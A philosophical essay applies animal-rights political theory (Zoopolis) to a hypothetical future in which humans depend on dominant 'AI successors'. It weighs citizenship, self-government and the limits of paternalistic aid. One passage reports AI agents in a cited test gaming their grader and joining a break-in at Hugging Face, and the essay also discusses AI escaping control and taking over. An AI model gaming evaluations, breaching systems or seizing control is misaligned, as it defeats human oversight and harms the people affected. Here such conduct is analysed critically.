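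Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. If he is right, humans might end up in different groups. One country could keep AI successors out by treaty while another came to depend on them completely. Donaldson and Kymlicka's scheme can accommodate this, since it already treats city pigeons and domesticated pigeons differently, but AI successors would then owe different things to different groups of humans.

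### The house mouse problem

The comparison with cattle is only partly accurate. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans become dependent, but nobody confines them or controls whom they have children with, so only one of the three marks of domestication is clearly present. AI successors could therefore argue that dependent humans are more like house mice. On this argument, humans took up a convenient way of living that AI successors never bred them for, so they are entitled to be left unharmed but not to a share of anything.

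Humans would have good replies to being classed as liminal animals, like mice. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that humans owe domesticated animals citizenship partly because humans have closed off the animals' other options. If AI successors took over the farmland and the power supply, they would have closed off human options too, even without breeding anyone. And unlike mice, which never took part in a scheme of cooperation with humans, humans would have spent decades working alongside AI systems and would have built the institutions that AI successors took over. They would be more like founding members of the society than like animals that had moved into its buildings.

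That last reply has no parallel in the animal case. Cattle came into a human society, whereas humans are the original members of the society that AI systems are entering. If AI successors ended up running it, they would have to explain why its original members had lost their place, and "you came to depend on us" would be a weak explanation. Still, the argument works best for people who have lived through the change. Their great-grandchildren might never have worked with an AI successor, and would have to claim membership by inheritance, or because they had been born into the society and had nowhere else to go.

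### AI as the domesticated party

At present, AI systems resemble domesticated animals under human control. Developers decide which systems to train, release and shut down. People own the hardware the systems run on and make the systems to be useful. At least in a loose sense, the systems are confined, their breeding is controlled, and they depend on people.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use domestication to answer the worry that evolution will make AI selfish. Natural selection tends to produce creatures that compete for resources and protect themselves, but breeders can select for docility, and so can AI developers and their customers. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates, while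 AI systems are domesticated, because people still decide which ones to develop. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that selection makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, and that nothing in its training would give it a desire to dominate.

That last claim is too strong. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2026 test at OpenAI that involved roughly 1,200 AI agents. The agents put much of their effort into working out how their grader operated and tricking or interfering with it. About 700 joined a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that reached its production systems. Selecting for good results does not necessarily select for obedience. Even docile AI would not guarantee that humans keep control, because gradual disempowerment does not depend on AI wanting to dominate anyone.

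Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could be very dangerous if it "went feral" and began to reproduce without human supervision. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than the three researchers suggest. However, AI now does a growing share of AI research, so people could keep the formal right to approve each new system while understanding less and less of how it was developed.

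In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined humans becoming to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He suggested that humans would probably be better off domesticated than wild, because the machines would need people to build and repair them and so would treat people well. He then called for the destruction of every machine. Butler based his prediction of kind treatment on the claims that people treat farm animals well and that eating the animals has added to their happiness. His argument offers little reassurance to anyone who shares Donaldson and Kymlicka's view of farming.

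Lo and Zhao test Butler's idea with a mathematical model in which some AI systems use resources to help humans and others use everything to copy themselves. Although helping leaves fewer resources for copying, it can work as insurance, because systems built on the same technology can all fail at once and humans may then repair the helpful ones first. This advantage disappears if humans cannot tell which systems were helpful, or if AI learns to repair itself. Even when helping survives, there may be too little of it to stop the human population from shrinking. But as long as AI cannot recover without people, it cannot drive the human population in the model to zero, because its own numbers fall too. The model leaves out deliberate planning by AI, but it makes precise the idea that humans and AI may each be domesticated to the other for a time.

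What humans and AI systems owed each other would change as AI went from domesticated to dominant. If AI systems were sentient, Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument about castes would seem to give them a claim to citizenship now, since people brought them into society to serve it. If they then escaped human control but stayed in human cities, they would resemble the feral pigeons and horses that Donaldson and Kymlicka class as liminal. They would have to decide what to do about humans only later, once they had more power. If society had already worked out fair terms for both sides, they could at least start from those terms.

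### Robots as members

Marx and Tiefensee (2015) have already put machines into the scheme of *Zoopolis* in *Of Animals, Robots and Men*. They reject citizenship for domesticated animals but argue that robots may one day be better candidates. They follow Donaldson and Kymlicka in holding that members of a society live in the same place and depend closely on one another. They add that members need a stake in public cooperation, and that citizens must be able to bear duties.

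To show that dogs lack such a stake, Marx and Tiefensee imagine a person living alone with a dog in a world without government or public services. The person's life goes badly, because people need public cooperation to get most of what they want. The dog's life may go perfectly well as long as the person feeds it, so its interests are tied to its owner and not to the public. A robot might be different. Their example is Myon, a humanoid robot that was learning to perform with an opera company in Berlin by observing and reacting to the people around it. If later robots formed their own goals and could reach them only by cooperating with others, they would have a stake in society much as people do.

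The test can also be applied to humans under AI predominance. Humans who relied on hospitals, courts and power grids run by AI successors would have a direct stake in that public order. They could also take on duties, so they would be better candidates for citizenship than any dog. But if each household had one AI system that met all its needs, the breakdown of the wider AI society might hardly affect the household, and its members would be in the dog's position. On this test, humans would have more reason to fear a devoted private keeper than a large impersonal welfare system, because the keeper could make them comfortable while leaving them without any public standing.

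Marx and Tiefensee also acknowledge that robots might quickly become far more intelligent than humans and have no need to cooperate with them. They write that robot citizenship might then be the least of humanity's worries. If membership requires close mutual dependence, humans who need AI successors but are of no use to them meet only half of the condition. Donaldson and Kymlicka can avoid this result because they think that those who make others dependent owe them a debt, but it is a more serious problem for Marx and Tiefensee.

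### Denizens without a path to citizenship

If humans did not become members, they might still become denizens. In their recent work, Donaldson and Kymlicka count everyone who shares a place, humans included, as a denizen of it, so they do not see this as a lower rank. Each group still governs its own society. On this model, humans under AI successors could keep their parliaments, schools and courts.

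In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, the political theorist Rainer Bauböck finds denizenship promising for liminal animals but not for people. Denizens are protected by a government that gives them rights and duties, but they have no part in authorising it and it does not claim to represent them. Coyotes lose little by this, since they don't want to join human society. For humans, liberal democracies have come to see this status as a problem unless it includes a path to citizenship. Bauböck adds that it would be a "terrible injustice" to withhold full citizenship from Indigenous peoples, even those with a claim to govern their own territory. A people may have good reasons to turn down citizenship in the state that colonised it, but the state should not make that choice for them.

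Bauböck writes about states and does not apply his argument to AI, but it carries over because humans under AI successors would be the same sort of beings as the migrants and Indigenous peoples he has in mind. They would understand that others were making the rules and would mind having no say. A human council that ran the schools but had no influence over where AI successors put power lines or how much water they took would not control much of what mattered in its town. Bauböck argues that humans need to govern themselves in a territory, not just share one. Denizenship would be acceptable as one option among others, but hard to defend as the only status humans could ever have.

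Citizenship might not give humans much political power, however. Bauböck doubts that domesticated animals can be equal citizens of a modern state. They can take part in small communities, such as the sanctuaries where Donaldson and Kymlicka describe rescued farm animals influencing how people lay out ponds and shelters. But national politics requires knowledge and abilities that cattle, unlike humans, cannot acquire through education. National institutions would still decide by law what the small communities could do. If the politics of AI successors was too fast or too complex for people to follow, humans would be in the same position. They might help run their neighbourhoods but have no say over the laws that set the neighbourhoods' powers.

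### One constitution or separate peoples

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and "artificial persons" would live under one constitution or as separate peoples. By artificial persons they mean AI systems with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life, the two things that make someone a person in politics on John Rawls's account. They do not think any current system qualifies, but they think future ones could, even without being sentient. Separate peoples would follow something like the model in *The Law of Peoples*, where Rawls asks what principles would be fair between whole societies. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether a human could choose to live under the artificial persons' constitution, or an artificial person under the humans' constitution. They leave all these questions open.

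Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's question of whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or be separate peoples is close to the choice between co-citizenship and self-government, which Donaldson and Kymlicka make for animals by looking at how each group lives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give reasons to think that a shared constitution would be difficult. An artificial person might copy itself many times and then merge the copies, so it would be unclear how many votes it should have. It also might not be vulnerable or dependent on others in the ways that give humans a reason to cooperate on fair terms.

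Voting is a much worse problem for humans in the reversed case. If every copy had a vote, AI successors could outvote humans by any margin they liked. If each AI successor had one vote however often it copied itself, humans might be safe for a while, but AI successors would decide what counted as one AI successor. Separate constitutions avoid the problem, because AI successors could not gain votes in a human country by copying themselves. This is a reason for humans to want self-government even where they share cities with AI successors and daily life points to a different status.

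If humans were domesticated, the right to leave would be important. Donaldson and Kymlicka think domesticated animals should be able to leave human society when they can do so safely, but admit that most cannot at present. People could move from an AI-run society to a human one only if a human one existed, with land, a power supply and doctors who could still work without AI.

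## Whether violence and suffering at home cancel the right to self-government

Even if humans had a country of their own, with land, power stations and doctors, AI successors could object that humans governed it badly. They could point to wars, murders and children who die of treatable diseases, and argue that a community which fails its members like this has no right to govern itself. Critics of *Zoopolis* have made much the same objection about wild animals.

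In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka make sovereignty depend on competence, a community's ability to meet the challenges its members face and give them a setting in which they can grow and flourish. They think wild animals are competent because they have evolved to live with predators, hunger and cold, and because their communities carry on even though individuals suffer and die. Horta replies that a population can carry on while nearly all its members die young.

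### Two survivors from two million eggs

Horta starts from how animals reproduce. The great majority, including invertebrates, fish, amphibians and reptiles, are r-selected, meaning they have a great many young and do little or nothing for each one. Since no population can grow forever, each parent has on average about one offspring that survives to maturity, however many it produces.

If a pair of cod lays two million eggs and the population stays the same size, on average two of the eggs, or one in a million, become adults. A pair of elephants also leaves about two survivors but loses far fewer young.

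Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, estimates how much Atlantic cod suffer in the Gulf of Maine, allowing for the many eggs that die before they could feel anything. He supposes that a million adults each lay two million eggs, two trillion in all, and that nearly all fail. He then assumes that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one-in-ten chance that young cod can feel, and that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. That comes to 200 billion seconds of expected suffering, or about 6,300 years, every time the cod breed.

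Male cod lay no eggs, so the total should be about half that. A bigger problem is that Horta uses the figure to support his view that suffering far outweighs happiness in nature, but leaves out the adults' lives. If cod breed once a year, a million adults live a total of a million years between spawnings. Even if adult cod also have only a one-in-ten chance of feeling anything, that is 100,000 expected years of sentient adult life, against about 3,000 years of dying. Whether suffering outweighs happiness then depends on how intense the suffering is, how long it lasts and how good an adult cod's life is. Horta calls his assumptions extremely conservative, and he may be right. If each young cod suffered for an hour, their suffering would total more than a million years.

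His argument about sovereignty does not need the comparison between suffering and happiness. It runs as follows:

1. What matters is whether individual animals can meet the challenges they face, not whether their population lasts.
2. Most sentient animals cannot, because they starve, fall to predators or die in some other way soon after birth.
3. Most wild animal communities are therefore not competent, and are more like "irretrievably failed states".
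4. They have never been in a better condition that outsiders could restore, and small rescues leave the cause of the deaths in place.
5. Sovereignty is valuable only because it protects the members' interests, so it cannot be a reason to leave most of them to die.

Horta concludes that respect for sovereignty should not stop people from helping wild animals on a large scale. He does not want them to try it yet, because nobody knows how to do it well. For now, he recommends research and modest help, such as vaccination.

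Horta takes much of his support for the last step from *Zoopolis*. Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that a dog's dependence on people is not bad in itself, and Horta sees no reason why dependence would be worse for a wild animal. They also compare a wild life without danger to a childhood without risk. Horta answers that adults let children take small risks but would still pull them out of a river full of crocodiles. When Donaldson and Kymlicka cite the Nazi invasion of Poland to show what is wrong with violating sovereignty, he replies that the invaders meant to benefit themselves at the Poles' expense, so the example has no bearing on a rescue that really is for the good of those rescued.

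Even if all this is right, sovereignty can still protect wild animals from some harms. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that killing an animal can make it worse off even if it would have been better off never being born. A bulldozer harms a young frog whatever the frog's prospects were, and sovereignty can keep out bulldozers even though it cannot keep out the herons that eat frogs. So a community that fails its members may have a weaker complaint against rescuers, but its complaint against developers is just as strong.

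### Rabbits, farmers and failed states

Social, K-selected animals have the best case for governing themselves, and Horta's numbers weaken their case least. Cormier and Rossi extend the objection to these animals in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*. They cite estimates that predators kill between 51% and 82% of the 73,000 to 86,000 Thomson's gazelles that join the Serengeti population each year, and that chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania kill 15% to 35% of the local red colobus monkeys in a year. They argue that if predators did this to a human society, everyone would call it a permanent catastrophe.

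Whether gazelles are still competent depends on how strict the definition of competence is. On a lenient definition, a community is competent if it does well enough given the dangers around it, so gazelles can be competent at living among cheetahs. On a strict definition, a community that cannot protect its members from a permanent catastrophe is not competent, however well it copes otherwise. Cormier and Rossi prefer the strict definition because they think people would apply it to one another. Nobody would call a society competent if it could not stop a long genocide of its own members.

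They nevertheless agree with Donaldson and Kymlicka that people should mostly leave wild animals alone. Their reason is that people know too little about ecosystems to prevent predation without causing greater harm. They accept that this reason could stop applying as knowledge improves, and they suspect that animal rights theorists came to see non-intervention as a principle only because people have never been able to intervene well. This view is alarming when applied to humans under dominant AI, because it would protect human self-government only while AI successors were bad at running human societies.

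The philosopher Josh Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, calls the problem the failed state objection and illustrates it with two imaginary countries. On Rabbit Isle, stoats live by killing rabbits, which breed fast enough never to die out. In Husbandria, marauders live by killing farmers. The farmers survive as a population and may even accept the marauders as a fact of life, but outsiders would still have a duty to intervene. Milburn argues that if surviving as a population is no defence for Husbandria, it is no defence for Rabbit Isle.

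Donaldson replied by email that farmers and marauders belong to the same species, while stoats and rabbits do not. Milburn answers that violence within a species is common too. Many fish eat their own young, and male lions kill other males' cubs. He also thinks the reply doesn't fit the rest of the theory, in which species matters very little. For example, Donaldson and Kymlicka expect people to feed their dogs and cats vegan food and to teach them to respect other animals of any species.

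### Japan and Honduras

Donaldson and Kymlicka also think the critics' standard for self-government is too high for any community. They write that murder rates in some Latin American and African countries are almost 100 times those in some East Asian countries, yet nobody would let Japan declare Honduras a failed state and take it over to make Hondurans safer. Other countries accept forcible intervention only for genocide, ethnic cleansing and other massive abuses.

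They give two reasons not to lower the bar for intervention. A lower bar would invite abuse, since a powerful state that wanted another country's wealth could always claim to be protecting the people there. And people care about more than safety. A police state with curfews and limits on movement might have very few murders, but most people would not flourish in it. Hondurans have an interest in living in their own way and making their own mistakes, even if the Japanese way is safer.

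Cormier and Rossi object to the comparison because failure comes in degrees, and violent death is far more common among wild animals than in any human society. They add that Honduras can reform, perhaps with help from abroad, while cod will never learn to protect their eggs.

Honduras supports the point about reform, because outsiders helped it reduce violence without taking over the country. In 2011 it had the highest murder rate in the world, 86.5 per 100,000 people, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *How Honduras Has Reduced Criminal Violence*. That year the bank began to support a reform of the national police. By 2024 the rate had fallen to 26, the lowest in 30 years, according to *Violence has gone down during Xiomara Castro's term*, an article by ACLED, which tracks political violence. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* gives a police estimate of about 15 for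 2025.

The same report is relevant to the point about police states. Honduras has been under a state of emergency since 2022, and the UN's human rights office has linked it to arbitrary detentions and extrajudicial executions. A Honduran could be glad that there are fewer murders and still object to the emergency. On Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, Hondurans should be the ones to weigh one against the other.

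Because this argument is already about human societies, it carries over to the reversed case more easily than most of the theory. But it leaves out the possibility that AI successors would answer to no one, whereas Japan would have to reckon with other states if it annexed Honduras on a pretext. Without such a check, abuse would be a greater worry.

### Living within ecological means

Donaldson and Kymlicka also object that their critics judge competence only by things humans do comparatively well, such as protecting members from violence and hunger. Wild animal communities are better at living within their ecological means and leaving enough for others, while most human societies use up their own resources and then take over animals' land to get more. Rawls held that no society may recklessly use up its own resources and then claim its neighbour's. Donaldson and Kymlicka add that outsiders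 may, and sometimes must, intervene to prevent this.

Milburn does not think this answers the objection. In his view, a state's primary responsibility is to protect its members from violence, and a good record on sustainability cannot make up for having no control over violence.

Wild animals pass the ecological test partly because of the deaths that Horta counts against them. Cod do not exhaust their food supply, partly because almost none of them grow up. If even one egg in a thousand survived, a pair would leave 2,000 adults instead of two, and the sea could not feed them for long. Wild animals deserve little credit for passing the test, since no cod chooses to limit how much it eats or breeds. Humans do worse on the test even though they are much better able to pass it. They could keep nearly all of their children alive and still live within their means by having smaller families and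 using less.

AI successors could use the test against humans, but it would justify only fairly narrow intervention. Rawls's principle concerns what a society does to its neighbours. It might let AI successors stop a mining company from clearing a rainforest, but it would give them no reason to run human courts or choose the school curriculum. They would also have to meet the standard themselves, and they would fail it if they took human farmland for power stations because they were short of electricity.

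### How humans die

Horta's premise that most members die young is mostly false of humans. The World Health Organization's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) reports that, at current rates, 37.4 of every 1,000 children born alive in 2024 would die before age five. So about 96 in 100 survive, compared with one cod egg in a million.

Humans are also far less likely to die by violence than many animals are to be killed by predators. The global murder rate fell from 5.9 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions*. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a database of armed conflicts, records about 244,600 deaths in wars and other organized violence in 2025, or about 3 per 100,000 people. Murder and war together kill roughly 8 people in every 100,000 each year. By the figures that Cormier and Rossi cite, predators kill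 at least 15,000 in every 100,000 red colobus at Gombe each year, more than a hundred times even Honduras's murder rate in 2011.

An estimated 4.9 million children under five still died in 2024, about 20 times the number of people killed by organized violence in 2025. The main causes, which include premature birth, pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, are largely preventable or treatable. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the death rate in the worst country is 57 times that in the best. On current trends, 27.3 million children under five will die by 2030, but 17.4 million of them would live if every country had the average death rate of rich ones.

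These deaths differ from the deaths of young cod because people already know how to prevent most of them. The death rate for young children has fallen by about 60% since 1990. The number of countries where more than one child in ten dies before the age of five fell from 41 in 2000 to three in 2024 (Niger, Nigeria and Somalia). Progress has slowed since 2015, though, and the number of deaths has hardly changed since 2022.

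People count a death from pneumonia as a failure because they can treat it. If AI successors could stop ageing, they might regard death from old age in the same way, and almost every human death would become evidence that humans were failing one another. Donaldson and Kymlicka resist this reasoning for both humans and animals. They think a theory of justice should take beings as they are, which includes people being mortal and gazelles living among predators. Cormier and Rossi object that a danger does not become a fixed feature of life just because nobody can remove it yet, and the objection also applies to ageing. But it would be strange to say that a community had lost the right to govern itself because someone else had invented a better medicine. AI successors could offer the medicine, though how far they could go beyond that is a separate question.

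### Killing by choice

Humans fare much better than wild animals on measures of violence and suffering, but they have much less excuse. An orca must kill to live, whereas no such need drove the massacres of civilians that Uppsala University records in the Sudanese city of El Fasher in 2025. Those massacres are the main reason deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians reached 76,500 that year, the highest number since 1994.

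Donaldson and Kymlicka defend the sovereignty of orcas by comparing them with humans. In a 2015 article that Milburn quotes, they write that human societies choose to kill billions of animals a year for food, yet nobody thinks this disqualifies humans from sovereignty. It would therefore be "breathtaking hypocrisy" to disqualify orcas, which kill because they have to. But AI successors could accept that humans and orcas should either both keep their sovereignty or both lose it, and conclude that both should lose it. They could even conclude that only humans should, since only humans had a choice.

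Milburn offers a reason why human violence need not cancel the right to self-government. He distinguishes a state that has failed at something from a failed state, which has lost control and is unlikely to get it back. Every existing state has failed at something, and he counts the treatment of animals, women and gay people among the failures. But human states still have control, even though they use it badly. He draws on the political theorist Bernd Ladwig, who argues that human communities, unlike animals, can learn morally, in that people can come to see that what they are doing is wrong and change it.

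Humans can understand that killing is wrong, so they are to blame for it in a way that orcas are not. But this understanding also means they could stop without anyone else taking charge. That gives them a stronger claim than orcas to be left in control, though also a greater duty to reform.

Milburn also argues that only beings who can understand right and wrong can violate rights. A mouse killed by a wildcat suffers but is not wronged, whereas a person who kills a mouse does wrong it. Outsiders therefore have less reason to stop predators in the wild than to stop human killers in another country. In the reversed case, this gives AI successors a stronger reason to interfere with human violence than humans have to interfere with lions. That reason applies to the people doing the killing, so it supports disarming a militia, but governing the militia's victims would need substantial further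 justification.

Cormier and Rossi argue that sovereignty over a territory shared by predators and prey may protect the predators' freedom at the prey's expense. Human victims could respond by forming their own country, but gazelles cannot. Some groups of humans cannot either, and a family in El Fasher gains little from the principle that outsiders should respect local self-government. Unlike a gazelle, though, the family can say whether it wants outside help and from whom, so AI successors would not need to guess and would have little excuse for not asking.

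### What AI successors could infer

Donaldson and Kymlicka say that anyone considering intervention by force should ask whether the violence is deliberate or a failure to protect people, whether there is gross negligence, and whether the people affected would welcome help. They should also ask whether the abuse is confined enough for outsiders to remove it, or so widespread that removing it might destroy the community. Predation gives little ground for intervention on any of these questions. Human violence, however, is often deliberate, and the deaths of millions of children from treatable diseases look a lot like negligence. So AI successors could correctly conclude that humans would have a weaker case than animals against outside interference.

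Even deliberate and avoidable abuse does not always justify taking away a people's self-government. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite a UN estimate that 200 million women are missing from the world, mostly in India and China, because of the killing and neglect of girls, sex-selective abortion and other practices. People could change these practices, yet nobody proposes to invade either country. One reason is that outsiders can hardly change customs that are part of daily life, though this reason could weaken if AI successors were better at it. The other is that people have an interest in finding their own path, which would still hold however well outsiders governed.

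AI successors also could not justify denying self-government to all humans by citing the failures of some. Violence and early death are unevenly distributed. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62% of battle deaths in 2025, and half of the world's deaths before the age of five occur in fragile and conflict-affected countries, where a quarter of babies are born. If each country holds its own right to self-government, a massacre in Sudan does not weaken Uruguay's right. If humanity held the right as a single community, the worst failures anywhere would count against everyone, which gives humans a reason to prefer many holders of the right to one.

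Even if human rule is bad, AI successors would also have to show that theirs would be better. Horta's remark about Poland is useful here, although he makes it in favour of intervention. He defends help that benefits those who receive it. If AI successors gained land or energy by taking over human territory, even someone who accepted his whole argument would have reason to doubt that the takeover was a rescue.

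The hardest case for humans is their treatment of farm animals. In Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory, these animals are members of human society, so people who slaughter billions of them a year are killing fellow members on a scale that no war approaches. This seems to count as a massive abuse. An AI successor that accepted the theory could reasonably conclude that humans had no right to run slaughterhouses. It could close them and leave parliaments, courts and elections in human hands, much as outsiders might end slavery in a country without annexing it. To justify taking over government as well, it would have to believe that humans could never learn to do without slaughterhouses, though some already have.

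## How far a stronger party may go in helping

AI successors that closed slaughterhouses run by humans would be stopping people from doing wrong. They might also want to help people who had done nothing wrong, by curing their illnesses or protecting them from disasters. Donaldson and Kymlicka do not think a stronger party should just stand back. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka says that "let them be" fails as a general theory of animal rights because it would mean rejecting every duty to aid, and hardly anyone rejects such duties towards humans. The difficulty is helping a community without ending up in charge of it.

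### The rule for aid

Cormier and Rossi list three conditions that *Zoopolis* sets for outside help to a whole community. The community must have suffered a natural or human-caused catastrophe, the help must support or restore its self-government, and the community must not reject the help. If all three hold, outsiders may help, and normally should. Mannino (2015), in *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature*, cites meteor impacts and devastating viruses as the book's own examples of such catastrophes.

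People may help a single animal even when there is no catastrophe, because doing so leaves the animals' way of life as it was. In the interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka gives the example of a hiker who makes a noise to stop a predator that is about to attack. People may also vaccinate a whole population against a new parasite, since the animals can go back to looking after themselves afterwards. Milburn notes that the duty to help is especially strong when people caused the disaster or made it worse. But as Kymlicka tells Marshall in *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*, people cannot use the harm they do to wild animals as a pretext for managing the animals' lives.

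The rule excludes help that could never stop. If people guaranteed one species its food, Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz, its numbers would rise, other species would suffer, and people would then have to protect those species too. If people changed how frogs breed so that fewer tadpoles died, they might have to find other food for the fish, birds and mammals that eat tadpoles. Each intervention would create the need for another. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) seeks a precautionary way of helping that takes such risks seriously. But Kymlicka also objects that permanent management would violate wild animals' right to live in their own way even if it worked, and this objection would also apply to a very competent AI.

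Mannino objects that one-off and systematic help differ only in degree. If the hiker ought to save one gazelle, the same reasoning applies to the next, and no single rescue marks the point where helping becomes managing. He is right that there is no sharp line, but the consequences still give a rough one. A cheetah that loses one meal will hunt again. If hikers saved every gazelle, people would have to feed the cheetahs or let them die out.

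It is also unclear what counts as restoring a community. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that modern ecology has refuted the idea of a "balance of nature", and that ecosystems that stay stable often do so because people intervene. If so, restoring a community could still mean giving its members back the ability to run their own lives, but it cannot mean returning the community to a natural balance. The first meaning also suits humans better, since their ways of life change from one generation to the next.

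### Zoos and sanctuaries

Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that ending predation would turn nature into a zoo. Falcons eat songbirds, so protecting the songbirds would require keeping the two apart, and the same is true of nearly all predators and prey. People would have to give each species its own enclosure and food supply, and control where the animals went, how they bred and whom they lived with.

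Horta thinks the word "zoo" is inaccurate. Zoos make money by exploiting animals, whereas this would be care, like a sanctuary's, and Donaldson and Kymlicka believe that domesticated animals can live well in sanctuaries. They answer that a sanctuary makes a rescued cow freer, because she can choose her companions and, if she likes, learn to live with less human help, but it would make a falcon less free. A marine sanctuary can keep human exploitation and pollution away from the Belize barrier reef, but to stop the animals there from eating one another, people would have to house them in separate compartments. Horta is right that the managers' motives would be better than a zoo's, but the animals would be just as confined.

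In Horta's other example, people could supply an uncaged population with food and contraceptives, so that it neither starved nor outgrew its food supply. They would still be permanently in charge of how many young the animals had. A herd of deer might never notice, and it is hard to say what the deer would have lost. If AI successors prevented famine among humans by secretly adding contraceptives to the water, the loss would be obvious, and the AIs would wrong even the people who never found out.

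The interviewer at GBS Schweiz puts a harder objection to Kymlicka: human civilization is a kind of managed zoo that protects people from hunger, disease and predators, so it seems unfair to deny other animals the same benefits. Kymlicka answers, much as he and Donaldson answered Cochrane about health care, that only humans and domesticated animals can live by a welfare state's rules without losing much of their freedom. To protect the sparrow in his back yard from hawks and owls, he would have to put her in some kind of cage. He accepts that after many generations the descendants of today's wild animals might be happy in a well-managed zoo. But today's animals would have to make the sacrifice, so he thinks the question is whether they would accept it.

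This reply works better for sparrows than for humans. Many people already live in welfare states, follow the rules and are glad of the protection. AI successors could give them food, housing and medical care without cages, and most might be content. An objection to AI care for humans would have to rest on who made the rules, whereas the objection to zoos can rest largely on the animals' misery. Kymlicka's point about generations applies to both cases. AI successors could not justify forcing a new way of life on living people by predicting that their great-grandchildren would like it.

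### Overriding a refusal

People often rescue a stray dog that tries to fight them off. Horta argues that the dog resists because it fears harm, and would accept the help if it understood. He thinks this reasoning supports feeding a starving population as much as it supports feeding one starving animal.

Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that paternalism is sometimes right, as when people hold a drunk person back from the edge of a cliff or vaccinate a child who is afraid of the needle. They think such acts are justified because they are temporary and leave the person able to live freely and develop afterwards. Lifelong captivity meets neither condition. Donaldson and Kymlicka also think it wrong to treat others as dependent in matters they can handle themselves, or to make them dependent, as humans did by domesticating animals.

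Donaldson and Kymlicka deny that wild animals resist people only out of momentary fear. They cite the historian Jason Hribal, who documented animals in zoos, circuses, aquariums and laboratories that tried to escape, attacked people, damaged property and stopped working, some after long periods under human management. Zoopolis also draws on field researchers such as Barbara Smuts, who wrote that people must respect animals' right to tell them to "get lost". Wild animals can come to trust people who keep their distance and help when the animals ask for it.

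The resistance Hribal describes is good evidence against captivity but weaker evidence against gentler help. Many of the places he studied confined animals for human purposes, so we can infer little from it about how a herd would respond to a well-run feeding scheme. Mannino adds that wild animals that avoid people are not really rejecting human management, because they cannot compare it with the lives they have.

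The conditions for paternalism would let AI successors pull a drunk person back from a cliff but would not let them become humanity's permanent guardians. A drunk person is impaired by the standard of their own sober judgement, which they will probably regain by morning. Childhood lasts many years, but a child will normally grow into an adult. Humans whose judgement is worse than an AI's are not impaired in this sense. They may never reach the AI's standard, so guardianship on that ground might never end, even if the AI successors called it temporary, much as colonial governments often claimed to be preparing their subjects for self-rule.

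### An asteroid, a cure for cancer and an end to war

Suppose an AI successor deflects a large asteroid heading for Earth. The rule allows this and probably requires it, because the impact would overwhelm human societies, and afterwards people could go on living as before without the AI having to govern anyone. Some people might object, perhaps because they distrusted AI or welcomed the end of the world, and the AI could not deflect the asteroid for everyone except them. But no group of humans has the authority to refuse a rescue on behalf of everyone else who would die.

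If humans could deflect the asteroid themselves, an AI that did it for them would be treating them as dependent in something they could manage. It should instead warn them and stand ready in case they failed. If the AI kept watch permanently, people might stop maintaining their own defences and come to need a protector, even though each deflection would be a single rescue. The rule doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, though it counts in the watch's favour that the AI would be controlling asteroids and not people.

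Suppose that humans ask AI successors to cure cancer. Cancer has always been part of human life, much as parasites are part of a gazelle's. A cure would therefore not reverse a sudden shock or restore an earlier condition. It would also reach far more people than a single act of kindness, so it is unclear how the rule applies.

Kymlicka's worry about chains of intervention is more useful here, and it implies that the form of the cure matters. If AI successors gave humans the recipe for a drug that human factories could make, the AIs' help could end there. If every patient needed a treatment that only an AI could design, humans would depend on AI indefinitely, and their doctors might lose skills, as the endoscopists who had relied on AI did. Either cure would have side effects, such as more pensions to pay, but humans, unlike deer with a guaranteed food supply, can deal with those by changing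 their own laws.

The rule also leaves open whether AI successors could refuse to help. Its main purpose is to prevent help that would damage a community or that the community does not want. Members of a shared society have a claim to health care, but the three conditions require aid to a separate people only after a catastrophe. AI successors could keep the cure to themselves without breaking the rule, even if they would lose nothing by sharing it. Kymlicka might well object, since he tells Marshall that justice between species involves more than non-interference. But the conditions for aid do not specify how much more a stronger party owes.

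Abolishing war through constant surveillance breaks the rule most clearly. The surveillance would have to continue forever, and the result would resemble the police state that Donaldson and Kymlicka reject despite its low murder rate. Yet their argument about zoos fits this case badly. Songbirds need cages to be safe from falcons, whereas people under surveillance might travel, marry and vote as they liked, and only those who planned an attack might ever meet the AI. Williams's first question of politics, whether a group can keep order in ways its members accept, explains the loss better, because an outsider would be keeping the peace for humans.

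Some cases here are unclear too. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that outsiders may use force to stop genocide, so an AI successor could stop a massacre and leave. If massacres kept happening, it would have to choose between returning each time and staying. Human governments might also ask AI successors to monitor weapons factories and nothing else, under a treaty the governments could end, much as states already let international inspectors visit their nuclear sites. Such monitoring could last for centuries without taking over how people live, so help is not wrong merely because it is permanent. The Indigenous treaties that Donaldson and Kymlicka take as models are also lasting relationships, which the parties have to keep renewing. Surveillance that humans could not end would be much harder to defend.

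### Whether death is a fixed limit

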